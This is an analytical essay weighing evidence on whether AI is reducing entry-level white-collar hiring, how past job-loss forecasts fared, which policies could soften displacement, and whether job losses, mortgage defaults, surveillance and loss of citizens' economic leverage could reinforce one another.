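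Tax and benefit records show a similar pattern. In *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker compared industries in each state by their exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped immediately, but by early 2025 it had largely recovered as a share of the workforce, which was now smaller, much as in the example of the million workers.

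The speed of that drop is a little suspicious. Few employers can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release, and the first version made too many mistakes to replace many juniors. Some firms may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but something else may also have begun to reduce hiring at about the same time.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

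The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it easier to move jobs abroad and harder to train juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth.

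| Allowing for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the relative fall in young people's employment, although this finding relies on a measure of sensitivity to interest rates from before 2020, which may not fit the rises of 2022. Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the fall.

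Adjusting for education has a much larger effect, halving the gap. The 8.0 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance. But it is unclear whether one should adjust for education. Language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so AI would hurt graduate occupations most, and the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect. If the pandemic instead left graduates less well prepared, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

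Over-hiring explains the beginning of the decline better than the rest. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to other occupations up to mid-2020, then fell by 30. By November 2022 the fall had only reversed the earlier rise, returning relative employment to its 2018–2019 level, but the decline continued for more than three years after that. Leaving out technology firms makes little difference.

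The evidence on offshoring is less direct. Young people's employment has also grown more slowly in exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as receptionist work, so offshoring is not the whole explanation. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring.

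The 19% figure is probably also too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's clients in the study are mostly larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged by 13 points in the payroll data. In a large government survey it lagged by only 2 points, which is small enough to be chance.

### Studies that find little effect

If AI were stopping firms from hiring juniors, we would expect the firms that use it most to have cut junior hiring the most. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this because Denmark lets researchers link surveys to official records of pay and hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

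The average effect of chatbots on pay and hours in Denmark was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in America, but firms that encouraged chatbot use didn't cut these jobs more than other firms did. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

The evidence is not conclusive even for those years. A firm that never adopts a chatbot may still stop hiring translators because its customers now use one or its managers expect to need fewer people soon. The records also end in December 2024, when most users had a chatbot to answer questions but few had an agent that could do a day's work.

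A more recent study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), examined unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class looks for work. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

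This result and the payroll figures can both be right, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and works in a café still counts as employed. Fortune puts underemployment among recent graduates at 42.5%. Underemployment usually means working in a job that doesn't require a degree, and the rate has been around 40% for many years, so the figure is weak evidence of a new problem. The survey behind Fairlie and Wu's results also includes fairly few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

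Broader measures do not show an upheaval either. In 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

Workers' share of America's national income has fallen, but AI may not be the cause. The share had been slowly falling for decades before chatbots existed, and chipmakers' profits also lower it, even when no one loses a job.

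AI is probably one of several causes of the fall in entry-level hiring. Its share of the fall is still uncertain, partly because the jobs most exposed to AI are also the most exposed to remote work and to changes in education.

### Could the losses come suddenly?

Factories had to buy and install each robot separately, but a software company can give every customer a new model on the same day. Thousands of employers may then find at about the same time that they need fewer clerks. Competition adds pressure to cut staff, since a firm that keeps its old staff may lose customers to a cheaper rival.

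Steady technical progress can also have abrupt effects. Suppose a job consists of ten steps, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors. It completes the whole job correctly only 60% of the time, so someone has to check everything. At 99% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 99% of the time. The job could look safe for years, then become easy to automate after one or two new models.

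A recession could speed up the disruption further. In good times, a firm that could manage with a fifth fewer clerks may wait for clerks to leave, because layoffs are expensive and upset the people who stay. When sales fall, it has to cut costs anyway, and it doesn't have to rehire when sales recover. Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found that most of the decline in American routine jobs since the 1980s took place around recessions. Hershbein and Kahn (2018) found that employers in the cities hit hardest by the 2007–09 recession raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, invested more in technology, and kept the higher requirements afterwards.

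A company can buy an AI subscription faster than it can reorganise, because someone has to connect the agent to old databases, decide who checks its work and retrain the staff. In a Danish survey, about 40% of workers in occupations exposed to AI had used chatbots at work even where their employers did nothing to promote them. But where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, only 28% used one every day, and only 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Of the chatbot users surveyed, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so the savings did not leave vacant posts for employers to cut.

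Liability and trust also slow the adoption of AI. A firm that replaces its accountants with an agent is still legally responsible for its tax return, and many patients want a doctor to explain a diagnosis even if software made it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they could within five years. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

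When an American city switched to mechanical telephone dialling, most of its operators lost their work almost at once, but the telephone company took decades to convert the whole country. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that the displaced operators were more likely to be out of work or in worse-paid jobs ten years later. Young women who came after them found other jobs, such as secretarial work. AI agents do not have to be introduced city by city, so the next generation may have less time to find other kinds of work.

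Attrition limits how fast employment can fall without layoffs. If 15% of workers leave each year, even a complete hiring freeze shrinks an occupation by only 15% a year. A faster decline would require mass layoffs, so a rise in layoffs in exposed occupations would be the clearest early warning. The payroll data showed no such rise up to June 2026, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues (2026) that layoffs have increased among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

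### How the forecasts have done

Predictions of large job losses have usually been early or wrong. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since then. Frey and Osborne mainly assessed what machines could do and gave little weight to whether employers would want to use them.

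In 2025, Amodei warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs and predicted 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years. About a year and a half later, US unemployment is 4.0%. The forecast could still come true by 2030, but even 10% unemployment would mean about 10 million more unemployed Americans than today.

Other forecasts are easier to check. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that this year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no spike. They also note that Sam Altman of OpenAI has admitted he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

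In one of the most cautious forecasts, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It is too early to judge the forecast, but it seems to have underestimated how many tasks AI can profitably do. The investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks companies have used AI as an excuse for layoffs, said that AI was not good enough to do the jobs they were cutting "until December" 2025. If he is right, we can learn little from data from before 2026 about what today's agents will do.

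Anthropic has since described three levels of disruption to the American job market. The headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) is a loss of a fifth of these jobs in four years. The Burning Glass Institute counts about 32 million white-collar jobs, so that would mean losing 6.4 million, or 1.6 million a year. The number has fallen by about 200,000 a year since April 2023, so the decline would have to be eight times as fast.

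With 15% of workers leaving each year, employers could cut their staff by a fifth in four years without layoffs, by replacing only about 64% of those who left. This makes the forecast more plausible than its size suggests. Most of the harm would fall on people trying to enter these occupations.

The consultancy McKinsey expects slower change. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need new jobs over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

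### What could soften the blow?

Losing a job does lasting damage even when new jobs are available. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at shrinking firms were still earning about 25% less after more than five years. Young people who start work in a recession recover better. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, but the gap faded over ten years.

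Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a job that pays less than their old one. A former American programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, to those aged 50 or over. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just above and below that age. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra tax they paid roughly covered the programme's cost.

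Wage insurance is the best-supported proposal for people who are laid off, but it would need higher limits for office workers because the old programme excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year. It would not help the people AI seems to have affected most so far, graduates who have not found a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

Retraining has a mixed record. Benjamin Hyman (2018) studied a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, whose benefits included training. Workers who were accepted earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were turned down, but the yearly advantage eventually disappeared. Programmes that prepare people for a particular industry, with employers involved, have done better. Katz and colleagues (2022) found that several of these raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes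 mostly served low-paid workers and screened applicants carefully, so a laid-off lawyer might gain much less.

Office workers may find it hard to know what to train for. McKinsey estimates that only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Funding is also limited, since RAISE US's $500 million would come to about $45 for each of the 11 million workers in McKinsey's estimate. Its pilot schemes could still be valuable if they test which kinds of training work before many more people need retraining.

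Earlier waves of displacement offer almost no evidence about taxes on AI profits. South Korea's "robot tax" of 2017, which people often cite as a precedent, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. A tax on profits could pay for wage insurance or training, but it would not stop employers from replacing people. A tax on using AI might, but it would also discourage uses that make workers more productive. A milder option is to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% but equipment and software at about 5%, so a company could save tax by automating a job even when the machine was no better than the worker.

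Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues in an essay described by Irwin and Brown that governments should keep people employed instead of relying on cash payments. He would spend some of the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and public services. Evidence from earlier layoffs supports his emphasis on full employment. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over their careers if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

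Full employment would also help newcomers, whom wage insurance leaves out. A government could pay part of a junior's wages for the first year or two, while they learn to do the work an AI model can't yet do. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired anyway. But Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019) found that a temporary French subsidy for hiring low-paid workers at small firms during the 2009 recession created jobs cheaply. They found this was partly because employers didn't expect the subsidy, so they could not delay hiring to wait for it. A permanent subsidy for junior office workers would probably cost more for each job it created.

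## Do job losses, market falls and surveillance reinforce one another?

Job losses could cause a financial crisis if enough well-paid people stopped spending and fell behind on their mortgages. They could also cause unrest, which a government might answer with more surveillance, and people whose work nobody needs might have less power to object. More people tend to fall behind on their mortgages where unemployment rises, and unrest in China led police to buy more facial recognition technology, but no study has shown that AI job losses have started either process. The idea that people lose political power once machines can do their work is still a conjecture.

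### From lost jobs to missed mortgage payments

The best-known account of such a crisis is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028 that the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. The firm labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%.

The trouble begins when companies replace office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. One company used to pay $100 million a year for staff and $5 million for AI, and now pays $70 million and $20 million. Because its total costs have fallen, it can keep buying AI in a recession. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. The best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of all consumer spending, according to the memo, so shops and restaurants lose more business than would be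 expected from the number of layoffs, and then cut their own staff.

Lenders suffer in two ways. Software companies that private equity firms bought with borrowed money lose customers and default, and much of that money came from life insurers, who were investing ordinary people's savings. Then homeowners with excellent credit records use up their savings and start to miss mortgage payments. When the story ends, missed payments are still well below their 2008 level, and the narrator fears a full mortgage crisis but one hasn't happened.

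The memo came out on a Sunday, and the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first time self-published fiction helped cause a market dip. Investors were also worried about new tariffs that week, so the size of the memo's effect is unknown.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman accepts that AI could ruin whole industries but denies that this would reduce total demand. If AI made tax advice $10 billion cheaper, advisers would lose $10 billion of income, but their customers would have $10 billion more to spend on other things. If the advisers would have spent 90% of that money and the customers spend 70%, total spending falls by only $2 billion. Krugman allows one exception, that people with large debts might have to cut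 their spending much more than the winners increase theirs, but he saw no evidence of this.

Mortgages are the obvious place to look for this effect. If the product manager in the story had a $4,000 monthly mortgage payment, it would exceed her whole income as a driver.

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, lists what would have to happen for AI to cause a lasting slump in demand. Companies would have to adopt AI much faster and replace nearly all labour, while governments did nothing and new investment stayed negligible. Computing would also have to remain plentiful, because otherwise rapid automation would push up its price until people became cheaper than AI for some tasks. Citadel also argues that output can't boom while demand collapses, since somebody must buy what the economy produces. This is a good objection to the memo's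 "Ghost GDP", output that supposedly never circulates. But in the memo output also falls from 2027, which is consistent with falling demand. An ordinary recession would also require much less than Citadel's list. US unemployment peaked at 10% in 2009, when nearly all work still needed people.

A milder possibility between the two positions is that output grows but workers are no better off for decades, without any crash. This would resemble the "Engels' pause", which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. During that period, around 1800, British output per person grew but wages stagnated.

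Companies might also automate too much even if they could all see the danger. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each company keeps all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only part of the lost sales. Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The worker replaces 30% of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal companies, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss, so it gains $66.50 while the industry as a whole gains $35. If each further task is harder to automate than the last, the companies end up automating almost twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

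The basic model holds output fixed, so weaker demand lowers prices but leaves nothing unsold. It therefore explains excessive automation better than a recession. It also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that excessive automation remains in versions that relax this assumption.

The link between unemployment and missed mortgage payments has better evidence. According to the New York Fed's *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026), the rate at which mortgages became seriously overdue rose by nearly 0.6 percentage points over a year in the counties where unemployment rose most, and by about 0.2 points where unemployment held steady or fell. But the increase was concentrated in poorer areas, which does not fit Citrini's story. In the poorest quarter of zip codes, the rate rose from about 0.5%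 in 2021 to nearly 3% in late 2025, while borrowers in the richest quarter were largely unaffected.

More recent figures do not show AI's influence either. McBride (2026), in *MBA*, reports that 4.42% of home loans were behind on payments in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.99% a year earlier, even though unemployment had fallen. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which collects the figures, points to wages that lag inflation and to rising credit card, car and student loan debt. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, quotes the New York Fed as saying that the share of mortgages becoming seriously overdue was still "low by historical standards".

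The memo also assumes that employees who fear for their jobs will save more and spend less, which looks doubtful. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings. This result is tentative because these workers may have had less left to save, and only about a tenth of those surveyed in December 2025 were worried.

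A rough estimate suggests that mortgage losses alone would be bearable. Americans owed $13.2 trillion on their homes at the end of 2025. If borrowers who owe 5% of that debt lost their jobs, a quarter of them defaulted, and lenders lost 20% of each defaulted loan, the loss would be $33 billion. If house prices fell so far that half defaulted and lenders lost 40%, it would be $132 billion, or about half of what American banks earn in a year. A bad recession therefore seems more plausible than a repeat of 2008, though the estimate leaves out losses on software companies' debts and the effect of lower spending.

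Governments can also keep job losses from leading to mortgage defaults. Unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, yet mortgage delinquencies fell to what the New York Fed calls artificially low levels, because Congress sent people money and let borrowers postpone payments. Citrini is right that low interest rates can't make an office worker's skills valuable again, but the 2020 aid kept people in their homes without doing that. The harder problem would be paying for such aid year after year if the jobs never came back.

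Causation could also run from financial trouble to job losses, since past recessions have sped up automation. In Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* (2026), the economist Gita Gopinath warns that a recession in the next few years could bring job losses "much bigger" than those after the 2008 crisis. This direction has more historical support than Citrini's, and the recession could start for reasons unrelated to AI.

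### From unrest to surveillance

People have rioted over labour-saving machines before. Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied the "Captain Swing" riots of the early 1830s, when English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Riots were much more common in parishes where the machines had spread, and less common where people could find other jobs nearby.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local authorities in China, such as municipal police departments, bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. They identified 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 using a database that automatically extracts events from news reports, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. They compared these with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from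 2013 to 2019.

Showing that the purchases reduced unrest is harder, because protests often die down by themselves. The researchers used the weather to get around this, since bad weather keeps people at home. Weather that would normally bring people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

Stanford SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation* summarises the finding that these contracts also helped the companies that won them develop more new software for both government and commercial customers. Unrest therefore led to better tools for policing later protests.

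This is the best-documented of the three links, but its measure of unrest may be unreliable. If cities that bought facial recognition also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the database would show a fall in unrest that had not happened. The police may have hired more officers or made more arrests at the same time, which could itself have reduced unrest. The study covers only cameras. Language models that can read private messages might help police find organisers before a protest starts, but no comparable study has measured this.

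The findings probably carry over to other autocracies with enough money and cameras. They apply less well to democracies, where unrest can have the opposite effect. After the protests over George Floyd's murder in 2020, Boston and Portland banned their police from using facial recognition. Other American cities kept it, so public anger does not reliably restrain the police. But protesters in Boston and Portland and their allies could use their votes to press for a ban, whereas residents of a Chinese city have no vote over the officials who buy the cameras.

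No study has followed a single place through both steps, from automation to unrest and from unrest to surveillance. If the whole sequence occurs, it could also make job losses last longer, because a government that can prevent protests has less reason to spend money on the people who would have protested.

### From unneeded workers to weaker citizens

Governments have selfish reasons to keep their people healthy, educated and fairly content. Workers pay taxes and can strike, soldiers can desert, and officials can refuse orders. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's work.

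In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI could remove these reasons. They compare it to the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil can neglect its people because it doesn't need their taxes. If AI did most of the work, companies and states would get their income from data centres and have little reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) sums this up as a weaker incentive to invest in people.

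*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that the economy, culture and the state have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Competition would push each of them to rely more on AI, and changes in one would reinforce changes in the others. For example, a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have reason to favour them over the workers they replaced, and those workers would have less money to campaign with. People could lose influence in this way even if no AI system were hostile or suddenly took over.

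The process could be too slow to decide any one election. If the share of government revenue that comes from people's work fell by two percentage points a year, it would drop from 80% to 30% in 25 years. But 25 years would give voters several chances to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Angry voters might interrupt it by taxing AI heavily or limiting its use while they still could.

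Resource-rich democracies are a partial test of the theory. Norway has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s, yet remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Botswana has relied on diamonds for most of its history, and its ruling party gave up power peacefully after losing the 2024 election. In research on the resource curse, Ross (2001) found less democracy in countries that depended on oil, but Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

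Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that a country should protect its institutions before AI becomes a main source of income. But oil gave the Norwegian government money without replacing Norwegian workers, who still run the hospitals and can strike. There is no precedent for a state that needs neither its people's taxes nor their work.

Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never hold a job again, and politicians court them because they vote. This is good evidence that the vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners used to work, and today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves, so support for a large group that had never had jobs might be less secure.

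The theory also overrates how much being needed protects people, because it helps them only if they can refuse to work. Slave owners depended completely on their slaves' labour, but this gave the slaves little protection. In Qatar, foreigners make up most of the workforce, but they can't vote and have much weaker rights than citizens, who live comfortably and do far less of the work. Qatar's citizens suggest another possible future, in which people who are not needed are well off but have little say in how the country is run.

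On this evidence, losing economic importance would probably weaken citizens where institutions are already weak, but might have little effect for a long time where institutions are strong. The loss is more worrying if the government can also watch everyone, because people who can't strike can normally still protest, and surveillance could deter them.

### Monitoring at work

Employers already use surveillance on their workers by recording calls, tracking deliveries and counting keystrokes, and this can benefit the business. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Thefts fell, but the larger effect was a rise in revenue of about 7%, apparently because servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling.

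That result does not seem to be typical. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance on average, though it slightly increased stress. The studies covered many kinds of monitoring, most much simpler than a language model that reads every message an employee sends, so the results can't show whether closer monitoring would work better or just cause more stress.

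A weak job market probably makes monitoring harder to refuse. A junior analyst who has searched for work for a year may accept a job where her employer records her screen, even if she would have turned it down with other offers in hand. The decline in entry-level hiring could therefore increase surveillance without any government involvement, but neither study measured this effect.

Monitoring could also speed up automation. Much of what experienced staff know is not written down, such as which supplier exaggerates or which client needs a phone call, and this slows companies that want to hand the work to AI. Recordings of how employees do their jobs could supply some of that knowledge as training data. Employees who suspect this have good reason to hide some of their methods from the monitoring.
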